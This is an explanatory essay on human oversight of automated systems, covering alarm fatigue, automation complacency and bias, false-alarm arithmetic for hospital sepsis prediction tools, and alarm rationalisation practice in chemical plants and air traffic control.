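# How much explanation of automated decisions human overseers need, given alarm fatigue and automation complacency

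## What overseers do and the four ways oversight fails

In human oversight of automation, a machine controls or recommends something and a person watches for its errors and corrects them. This overseer might be a pilot using an autopilot, an operator in the control room of a chemical plant, or a nurse or doctor who receives advice from prediction software. Overseers need to tell good outputs from bad ones, and their ability to do so depends partly on the information that comes with each output. They miss errors when they get too little information and stop reading when they get too much. Researchers have studied this problem for decades, first in cockpits and process plants and more recently in hospitals.

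Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a sepsis alert that Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, dealt with in the emergency department a few years ago. An elderly woman had just arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Because early treatment matters a great deal, the hospital had tied a protocol to the flag. The charge nurse told Hart to get the woman into a room at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and a large amount of fluid could build up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead,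 which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The published account doesn't establish whether the woman had sepsis, so the flag may have been correct. If Hart was right, the mistake was in the treatment that the protocol attached to the flag, and he found the evidence by looking at the patient.

### The overseer's task

An overseer has to notice each output, judge how far to trust it (and so how much to check it), check it against other evidence, and then act on it or override it. Hart did all of this in a few minutes. Each step has its own typical failure.

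Overseers can fail to notice problems because of alarm fatigue, a weaker or slower response to alarms after exposure to many that are false or need no action. For on-screen messages, this is usually called alert fatigue. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on a US government-funded patient safety site, cites one hospital where the monitors on 66 intensive care beds generated more than 2 million alerts in a month. Clinicians should ignore most warnings from prescribing software, but they then ignore the serious ones too. The share of alarms that are true is called the positive predictive value, and when it is low, ignoring any given alarm is usually correct.

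The danger at the judging step is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its risk of error warrants. A complacent nurse sees the output but accepts it without checking it enough. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks to handle and when they are at the end of a shift.

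Overseers can also over-check, which means verifying automated steps when the checking does more harm than the errors it prevents would. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which pulls nurses away from patients already flagged as high risk. Kaiser replied that its monitoring tools are rigorously tested and that decisions remain with care teams. Being right about half the time is fairly good for a medical alarm, and whether these checks amount to over-checking depends on what nurses find when the alerts are true.

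Automation bias does harm at the last step, when the overseer acts on the automated advice or overrides it. It means giving that advice more weight than the other available evidence justifies. Writers do not always separate it from complacency. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes it as accepting the machine's guidance and ceasing to look for confirmation, which could fit either term. A workable test is whether the person already had the contrary evidence. Hart had told the charge nurse about the kidneys, so insisting on fluids because of the alert looks like bias. If nobody had examined the woman, it would have been complacency.

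An explanation helps only overseers who are free to act on it. Some comply with outputs they doubt because they do not feel free to override them, which is a different problem from alarm fatigue or complacency. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, once doubted a sepsis prompt but drew the patient's blood anyway. According to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review, overriding the prompt would have required a physician's approval, and Beebe believed she could be disciplined if she was wrong. The test came back negative, so she had judged the prompt correctly, but her judgment did not change what happened. UC Davis replied that it recommends such protocols without requiring them, and that it does not discipline nurses for an override unless it blatantly violates standards of care. Other nurses probably share Beebe's worry, since Wells and Park (2026) found in *AI Comes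 for Nursing* that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool errs.

### Errors of commission and omission

The resulting errors take two forms. A commission error is following wrong automated advice, such as giving the fluids because the flag came up. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no prompt, as when a nurse misses sepsis in a patient the software never flagged.

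*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both omission and commission errors among participants who prescribed drugs with decision support that was sometimes wrong. Correct support cut their prescribing errors by 58.8 percent compared with working unaided, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6 percent. When the software failed to warn of a prescribing error, participants missed 28.7 percent more errors than they did without software. Omission errors were somewhat more common than commission errors, but the difference was statistically significant only in simple tasks with interruptions.

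The omission result matters for any policy built on explanations, because when a tool fails to warn, the overseer has no explanation to read. Overseers can guard against missed warnings only if they know beforehand which kinds of cases the tool tends to miss.

Two further terms describe outcomes, whatever their cause. Over-reliance is accepting automated output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. Complacency and automation bias both lead to over-reliance. Alarm fatigue mostly leads to under-reliance, because overseers start to ignore true alarms along with false ones.

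### What an overseer can be told

Human factors researchers often sort this information using the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* describes its three levels: the system's current state, goals and progress; the reasoning behind its behaviour, and its limitations; and predictions, with probabilities of success or failure. A person who must decide what to do about a single recommendation benefits from slightly finer categories, plus documentation on the tool as a whole.

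| Kind of information | What it covers | Example for a sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|
| Status | What the system is doing now, and with what data | Whether the latest laboratory results have reached it |
| Reason | What drove this output | The vital signs and test results that raised the score |
| Confidence | How likely this output is to be right | A risk score, or a mark that the case is unfamiliar |
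| Expected result | What will probably happen if the overseer follows the advice | The effect of a large dose of fluid on this patient |
| System-level documentation | Purpose, training data, validation, performance and limits | The share of sepsis cases the tool catches, and in which hospitals |

The first four kinds concern a single output and together make up case-level explanation. System-level documentation describes the tool and stays the same from one patient to the next. People call both "transparency", which causes much confusion because a nurse can have either without the other.

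COMPOSER, a sepsis model in two emergency departments at UC San Diego, supplies several of these. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software takes in fresh data every hour and estimates the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours. If the score passes a threshold, the nurse who opens that patient's chart sees a warning with the model's top reasons, and can answer that there is no suspected infection, that treatment is already under way, or that the nurse will notify a doctor immediately. If a patient is too unlike those in the training data, the model labels the case "indeterminate" and raises no alarm. At the system level, the team set the threshold to catch 80 percent of sepsis cases and checks every two weeks whether performance has slipped. Earlier work had put the positive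 predictive value at that threshold at 20.1 percent.

Nurses received only 1.65 alerts each per month and left about 5.9 percent of alerts unanswered. Of septic patients, 9.5 percent died in hospital, compared with the 11.4 percent that a statistical model projected for the same months without the tool. This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. The reasons were introduced together with the low alert rate, the "indeterminate" label and months of staff training, so the comparison can't show how much they contributed.

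Overseers lack different kinds of information in different cases. Beebe lacked the reason: "I can't know why. I just have to do it." For Hart's patient, a list of reasons might have changed very little, since everyone could see the low blood pressure. The missing information was the expected result of giving fluids to someone with failing kidneys. COMPOSER's warning would not have supplied that either, because it forecasts the disease and not the effect of treatment.

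*Supporting Human-AI Teams* (Endsley, 2023) distinguishes display transparency, which is current and forward-looking and helps a person understand the situation, from explanation, which mostly looks back and helps them understand how the system behaves. Explanation can wait for a quiet period or a training session. In a time-critical decision, one that the overseer must make before there is time to review the basis of the advice, the explanation must come beforehand.

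### Why a cure for one failure can feed another

Alarm fatigue and over-checking come from too many demands on an overseer's attention, while complacency and automation bias come from too little independent scrutiny. Most remedies either reduce or increase how much overseers check, so they tend to ease one pair of problems and worsen the other.

A hospital that fears missing sepsis can make its software more sensitive, but its staff will then see more false alarms. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* examined the intensive care unit of Mott Children's Hospital, where automated sepsis alerts fired more than twice as often as desirable, and often after the bedside staff had already recognised the condition. Routine respiratory treatments set off about 15 percent of the alerts. But as warnings become fewer and better, it becomes more natural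 for staff to assume that no warning means no problem, which is how omission errors happen. Developers also hesitate to remove alerts, according to PSNet, because they fear liability if a patient comes to harm without a warning.

Mandatory checks meant to counter complacency can add to the alarms. At Mott, the bedside nurse had to fill in a second screening form after each primary alert. If the nurse did not complete it as designed, the alert continued, which caused some of the excess follow-up alerts. A completed form also doesn't guarantee that anyone has thought about it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) noted that operators used to be made to keep a log so that they would attend to a steady process, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

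Giving reasons is the most promising of the three remedies, but its effects are the hardest to predict. Clinicians want reasons. In *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff opinion, some professionals said they distrusted sepsis alerts because the algorithms were opaque, as well as because of false positives and alert fatigue. Work outside medicine is mostly encouraging. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* found indications that operators do better when a system explains its proposals, and that a well-designed display can achieve this without adding mental workload. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that most studies also found decisions take no longer, so the fear that operators will have too much to read seems overstated,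 at least for the displays researchers have tried. But some studies found no benefit, and in some the extra information made people more inclined to agree with the advice, and so worse at telling good advice from bad.

One hospital's experience suggests how that could happen on a ward. Its sepsis software gave no reasons for its alarms, and doctors kept demanding them. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that nurses began reviewing flagged patients' charts so they could defend the warnings. This was extra work, and it was wasted when the alarm was false, but it was also an independent check that the nurses made because the software gave no reasons. If the software supplied a reason, a busy nurse could read it to the doctor without opening the chart. Nobody seems to have measured whether nurses do this, and a survey asking clinicians whether they would like explanations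 will not detect it.

### Bainbridge's argument

All of this assumes that an overseer with the right information could do the job, which Bainbridge doubted. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the result and take over when something goes wrong. But manual skills decay without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. A person in active control also keeps a mental picture of what the plant is doing. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift. Someone who must step in suddenly doesn't have it, and has to act on minimal information when the process is probably misbehaving and needs more skill than usual. Checking the computer's decisions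 as they happen is no easier, because the computer was installed to decide faster and on more variables than a human can. Bainbridge concluded that if people must monitor these decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even where this is technically less efficient.

Her argument fits some overseers better than others. Hart examined patients all day as well as monitoring, and he caught the problem with a skill he had used that same shift. An operator whose whole job is to watch screens gets no such practice, and a nurse gets less of it as the work moves from the bedside to reviewing software output. *The ironies of human factors*, a 2025 paper, restates her point that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking at or looking for.

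Overseers' attention is also limited. Citing mid-twentieth-century vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect rare faults, but it is then unclear who will notice when the alarm itself is faulty. A large plant also needs a great many alarms, and she warned that their flashing red lights "will confuse rather than help."

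## Why false alarms lower the response to real ones

Bainbridge worried about plants with too many alarms, but even a single alarm can cause trouble. An alarm for a rare event will usually be false, even if the detector is fairly accurate. Overseers learn this from experience, and many then respond to the next alarm more slowly or ignore it, whether or not it is real.

### How a fairly accurate detector gives mostly false alarms

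Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of yes-or-no detectors, sorts their outputs into four groups. If the condition being monitored is present, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If it is absent, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that set off the alarm, and specificity is the share of cases without it that do not.

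Both of these figures start from the patient's true state, which the overseer doesn't know. A nurse who hears an alarm needs the positive predictive value instead:

positive predictive value = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis tool on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom (2 percent) have sepsis. With a sensitivity of 80 percent, the tool flags 16 of them and misses 4. With a specificity of 90 percent, it also wrongly flags 98 of the other 980 patients. Staff therefore get 114 alarms, of which 16 (14 percent) are true.

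This tool is right about 898 patients in 1,000, so its maker could fairly advertise 90 percent accuracy. A tool that never sounded would be right about 980. Accuracy is a poor measure of an alarm for a rare condition because it mostly counts the easy cases, in which the patient doesn't have the condition and the alarm stays silent.

The same tool would give a much higher share of true alarms on a ward where 10 percent of patients had sepsis. It would give 80 true alarms and 90 false ones there, so 47 percent would be true. On the original ward, specificity would have to rise to about 98.4 percent for half of the alarms to be true. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that positive predictive value is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

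The threshold is the score at which the alarm sounds. Moving it reduces either false alarms or missed cases and increases the other, but doesn't make the tool any better at telling septic patients from others. The table shows this for the same 1,000 patients, using the textbook assumption that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | True alarms | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
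|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | 310 | 6% |
| Middle | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| High | 12 | 8 | 30 | 29% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low catches three more patients but adds 212 false alarms, or about 70 for each extra patient caught. Raising it from middle to high misses four more patients but avoids 68 false alarms, or 17 for each extra patient missed. The best threshold also depends on how bad a miss is and what staff have to do when the alarm sounds.

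At the middle threshold there are about six false alarms for every true one, so answering all of them makes sense if ignoring a true alarm does more than about six times as much harm as answering a false one. For sepsis, this is easily true if answering means a two-minute look at the patient, but much less clear if it means giving a large dose of intravenous fluid. An overseer who ignores alarms that are each 14 percent likely to be true will therefore usually be right that an alarm is false, but may still be following a bad policy.

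### What people do when most alarms are false

Psychologists call a weaker response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. The classic work on it is Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. In his experiments, Breznitz threatened volunteers with electric shocks, called off the threat, and found that they reacted with less fear when he threatened them again. These experiments were mainly about fear, though, and a plant operator can act on an alarm without being afraid.

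Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with cockpit alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10 percent or so responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

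Probability matching does badly when people can't tell which alarms are true, even though it feels like a sensible compromise. If 75 percent of alarms are true, someone who answers every alarm is right 75 percent of the time. Someone who answers three-quarters of them at random is right only 62.5 percent of the time, and ignores a quarter of the real emergencies while answering most of the false alarms.

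Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found more mixed results when they looked at individuals. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an automatic quality check raised an alarm for containers that seemed faulty. For every group, the check caught 80 percent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 percent of good ones. The researchers varied only how common faulty containers were in each group, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of alarms were true. The students practised with feedback and then saw the exact figures. They could not check an alarm before deciding how to respond.

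In the second half of the experiment, students whose alarms were true 10 percent of the time answered about 16 percent of them, while those whose alarms were true 70 or 90 percent of the time answered nearly all. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, students behaved quite differently from one another, although the group averages looked like probability matching. Of these 35 students, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically all.

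The 16 participants who ignored nearly every alarm had a good strategy for scoring points. A wrong decision lost two points whether it was a miss or a false alarm, so ignoring every alarm earned the most when fewer than half were true. It also left more time for the arithmetic, which earned points too. Outside the laboratory, misses usually do far more harm than false alarms, and ignoring alarms can kill someone. Manzey and colleagues conclude that where operators can't check an alarm and misses are much worse, employers should order them to respond every time, as airlines generally do for collision-avoidance alarms in the cockpit.

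According to Manzey and colleagues, an experiment by Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded quickly when 39 percent or more of the warnings were true, with a clear shift to slow responses at 25 percent. The point at which responses slow probably depends on the payoffs and on what other work people have to do. For most of the hospital alarms described below, the share of true alarms is under 25 percent.

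### Compliance and reliance

An alarm system also gives information when it is silent. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system, an idea that came out of Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). Compliance is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance is trusting its silence and so not looking for trouble until it sounds.

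Compliance with alarms and reliance on silence can reasonably differ for the same tool. In the sepsis example, an alarm is correct 14 percent of the time, while silence is correct for 882 of 886 patients. A nurse would be right to doubt the alarms and trust the silence, although trusting silence is dangerous once overseers stop checking altogether. If people judged alarms and silence separately in this way, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance.

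Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Eight had no alarm and eight had a perfect one. Another eight had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last eight had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty alarms were therefore right in 60 percent of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

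The false alarms did more damage. Students whose system gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with a perfect system. They eventually agreed with 93 percent of the true alarms, so the delay probably came from double-checking the gauge. They also tracked the target worse while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept glancing at the gauge even though this alarm never missed a failure. Misses reduced reliance, as Meyer's distinction predicts, but did not reduce compliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may be so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as error-prone.

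Not all studies find this spillover. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, false alarms had no obvious effect on how much students trusted the system when it was silent, though the experiments were not designed to test for one. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a tracking task similar to flying while an alert warned them of nearby traffic. As false alerts increased, the pilots complied less, but their tracking improved. They seem to have discounted the alerts and given more attention to tracking. Dixon's students may have found that harder because their gauge took some mental arithmetic to read, so starting late on a real failure hurt their performance. Each group had only eight people, so it would be unwise to make too much of the difference.

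*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis of 20 studies, found that an unreliable aid can still be better than none, but that people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70 percent. The kind of error matters as well as the number of errors. Both faulty alarms in the 2006 experiment were less than 70 percent reliable, but only the one with false alarms made students significantly worse at detecting failures than students with no alarm.

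The 70 percent figure is easy to misapply to medicine. The invented sepsis tool exceeds it, since it is right about 90 percent of patients, but 86 percent of its alarms are false. In the 2006 experiment, half of all trials contained a failure, so overall reliability was a fair guide to how likely an alarm was to be correct. That isn't true when only 2 percent of patients have the condition, so a hospital that wants to predict how staff will treat an alarm should look at the positive predictive value.

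### Alarm counts in hospitals

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) has the most thorough count of bedside alarms. It covers every alarm from the patient monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, throughout March 2013. This is probably the hospital that PSNet cites. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

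Four nurse scientists then reviewed 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, using the stored heart tracings, blood pressure and oxygen readings, and judged 88.8 percent of them false. The rate was 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, but 97 percent for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the recordings, accounted for 45 percent of the alarms judged. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to a typical patient, and much of the problem may come from a few patients whom the monitor reads badly.

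Many of the true alarms needed no action either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device was already stopping the episodes, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. A nurse who responds to one of the other 156 finds nothing to do, and probably learns much the same lesson as from a false alarm. Yet the 12 long episodes were all life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

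Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't record how staff responded to them. Prescribing software records the response, because a doctor usually has to dismiss a warning to continue. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. An override isn't necessarily a mistake, since a doctor warned about an interaction may know that the patient has taken both drugs together for years.

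Epic Systems, a large American maker of hospital record software, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18 percent) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 percent). By these figures, about 12 percent of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

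Even the 12 percent figure overstates how useful the alerts were, because doctors had often started treatment already. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert. That rate is probably closer to what the staff experienced than the 12 percent.

Epic disputed the results, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to date the onset of sepsis. Any positive predictive value for sepsis depends on how sepsis and its onset are defined.

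Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still had the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, with each version set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases at each site. Between 13 and 26 percent of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old one. The new version's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. About three-quarters or more of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis.

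The share of alarms that are true depends partly on how common sepsis is among the patients. The model separated septic patients from others better at MetroHealth in Cleveland than at Oregon Health & Science University, and its specificity was higher (96 percent compared with 88). But 20 percent of the alarms at MetroHealth were true, compared with 26 percent at Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common among the patients in the analysis (6.4 percent compared with 1.8). The score needed to catch 60 percent of cases also ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different number of alarms.

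These figures count each patient once, while the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) measured the difference this makes in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston where the second version was running without showing its scores to staff. They found that 14.5 percent of alarms were true when counted by patient, very close to the invented example. Only 4 percent were true when they counted each prediction and required sepsis to follow within eight hours, which is 24 false alerts for each true one.

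A nurse's experience would probably fall between the two, since hospitals often mute repeat alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model did barely better than chance at identifying who was about to develop sepsis, probably because early false alerts silenced later true ones. The hospitals had not tuned their copy of the model to their own patients, so a tuned version might do better.

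### Whether "fatigue" is the right word

There is little evidence that alarm fatigue works as its name suggests, with alarms wearing people out and rest restoring them. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue and lack good evidence on how closely it follows the number of alarms. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. A survey this small could easily miss a modest difference, and nurses who can't stand the alarms may have already cut their hours. Still, if exposure alone caused alarm fatigue, the nurses who worked more days ought to have reported more of it.

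Desensitisation differs in that people stop noticing a sound that rarely matters, as they do with a ticking clock. A widely reported death in 2010 seems to fit this explanation. Drew and colleagues recount that a monitor at a medical centre gave several low heart rate alarms before a patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. We might expect someone who had heard the alarms and decided they weren't worth answering to remember at least one. But people also forget routine decisions, and what staff recall in an investigation is weak evidence of what they noticed at the time.

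Others think that people notice the alarm but judge from experience that it probably isn't worth the interruption. The later experiments by Manzey and colleagues give the best support for this rational discounting. They repeated the chemical plant task with 80 new students, who could now open the raw data and see whether an alarm was true. A check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do the arithmetic. Ignoring alarms nearly disappeared. Even when 90 percent of alarms were false, students checked most of them, and no student ignored 90 percent of them. False alarms were as common as before, so if they had dulled the students' hearing or attention, the option to check should not have made such a difference.

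A heavier workload can make people ignore alarms again. In a third experiment, making the check take about 14 seconds changed little. In a fourth, the researchers kept the shorter check and gave 60 students another task, replacing coolant in the plant. Students ignored most alarms when only 10 percent were true, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90 percent. This doesn't really count against rational discounting, because busier people give up more to make each check. But it does mean that a hospital could cause a cry-wolf effect by cutting staff, even if its alarms stayed the same.

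These students worked for about an hour at most, so their behaviour can't show how a year of bedside alarms affects a nurse. COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, provides some evidence from ordinary hospital work. Its alerts were expected to be true no more often than those at several of the Epic sites, yet nurses answered nearly all of them, although answering meant only choosing a response on the screen. Nurses may tolerate a low share of true alarms if alarms are as rare as COMPOSER's.

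Rational discounting does not easily explain some of the evidence on drug alerts. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues found that prescribers overrode 53 percent of about 157,000 alerts. The researchers judged about half of the overrides they reviewed appropriate. Prescribers overrode about 78 percent of both allergy warnings and warnings about doses for patients with poor kidney function, but 92 percent of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12 percent of the kidney overrides. If prescribers had discounted each type of alert according to its record, they would have heeded the kidney warnings far more often. They seem instead to have formed one low opinion of the alerts and applied it to all of them, much like the students in the 2006 gauge experiment.

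No single account explains all of these findings. Discounting explains most of the laboratory results, and workload determines how strong it is. Desensitisation may well add to it over months of exposure, but short experiments can't detect that. A better on-screen explanation won't help nurses who have stopped noticing an alarm, but if they are discounting it, information that lets them check it in a few seconds could change what they do. A list of the reasons behind a score is only partly useful for this, because it explains why the alarm sounded, not whether the patient is ill.

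Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested this among air traffic controllers in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may come too close, at five facilities and found that 47 percent of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss or respond late to more of the true ones, and aircraft did not actually come too close more often there. By contrast, students in the 2006 gauge experiment whose alarms were true about as often, 56 percent of the time, responded about four times more slowly than students with a perfect alarm.

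The likely reason is that controllers were already watching the same aircraft on radar. They often acted before the alert sounded, so it added little to what they knew, and checking it took little effort. A nurse with several patients behind closed doors cannot watch them all in the same way.

The result may not hold where false alerts are much more common, since 47 percent is a low rate compared with many alarms. Five facilities is also a small sample for finding a trend. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were nuisances, a category that can include correct but unnecessary alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports on a system in West African upper airspace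 that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, of which experts classified 313 as false.

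## How control rooms, cockpits and hospitals limit alarms

Even true alarms help little if too many arrive at once. On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel that could not drain. The liquid overwhelmed the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

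Engineers call this an alarm flood. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' body, defines it as more alarms than an operator can effectively manage, such as more than ten in ten minutes. If the two operators at Milford Haven shared the work equally, each had about 125 alarms in ten minutes.

Alarm floods happen because the parts of a plant are connected. When a compressor stops, pressures, flows and temperatures around it pass their limits, and each triggers its own alarm. Most of these alarms are true, so their positive predictive value may be high, but they add nothing for an operator who already knows that the compressor has stopped. Someone has to decide beforehand which alarms the operator needs, because better sensors would not prevent these floods.

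### Deciding which alarms should exist

The process industries limit alarms through alarm rationalisation, in which a team of engineers and operators reviews a plant's alarms one by one. EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, first issued its guide to this process, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The current edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation published the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009 and revised it in 2016. The international standard IEC 62682 builds on ISA-18.2, and HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists the British version of IEC 62682 as good practice.

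The team first asks whether the operator has to do anything. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a response," according to Control Engineering's *Implementing Alarm Management per the ANSI/ISA-18.2 Standard*. A message that a pump has started on schedule is not an alarm by this definition, even if it is accurate. The plant can record it in a log, where it won't interrupt anyone.

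If the alarm passes, the team works out what will happen if nobody responds, then records the likely cause, the corrective action and how long the operator has to act. A guide from Rockwell Automation, which sells control systems, adds a "confirmation" entry on how the operator can tell that the alarm is genuine. If the operator would need more time than is available, the alarm cannot protect the plant, and the engineers have to make it sound earlier or automate the response.

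Next, the team sets a priority, normally from the severity of the consequence and the time available. It also chooses the limit at which the alarm sounds. Alarms that fail the review go, as do duplicates that report both a fault and its effects. The record for a surviving alarm might look like this invented one for a drum that catches liquid before it reaches a flare:

| Entry | High liquid level in the flare drum |
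|---|---|
| Cause | Liquid is entering faster than the pump removes it |
| Confirmation | A second level gauge also reads high |
| Consequence | Liquid enters the flare line, which may break |
| Corrective action | Start the high-capacity pump; if the level still rises, cut the feed |
| Time available | 10 minutes |
| Priority | High |

In its summary of the Milford Haven accident, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) recommends critical high-level alarms on flare drums so that operators start removing liquid promptly. It also recommends documenting the necessary responses and limiting alarms to a number the operator can monitor effectively.

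Reviewing every alarm on an existing plant takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that many plants start with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. A faulty sensor whose reading hovers around the alarm limit can produce a large share of all alarms, and a short delay or a small dead band around the limit may stop them. A plant with badly distributed alarm priorities needs the full review, because changing priorities one at a time can make the problem worse.

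The record also sets how much an alarm must explain. Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts* limits this to four things: what is wrong, what the operator should do, how quickly, and what will happen otherwise. The operator doesn't need the sensor's history or the engineers' reasons for choosing the limit. Engineers can write the explanation in advance, when nobody is in a hurry. The safety consultancy exida notes that both ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 endorse giving operators these written responses, often called "alarm help".

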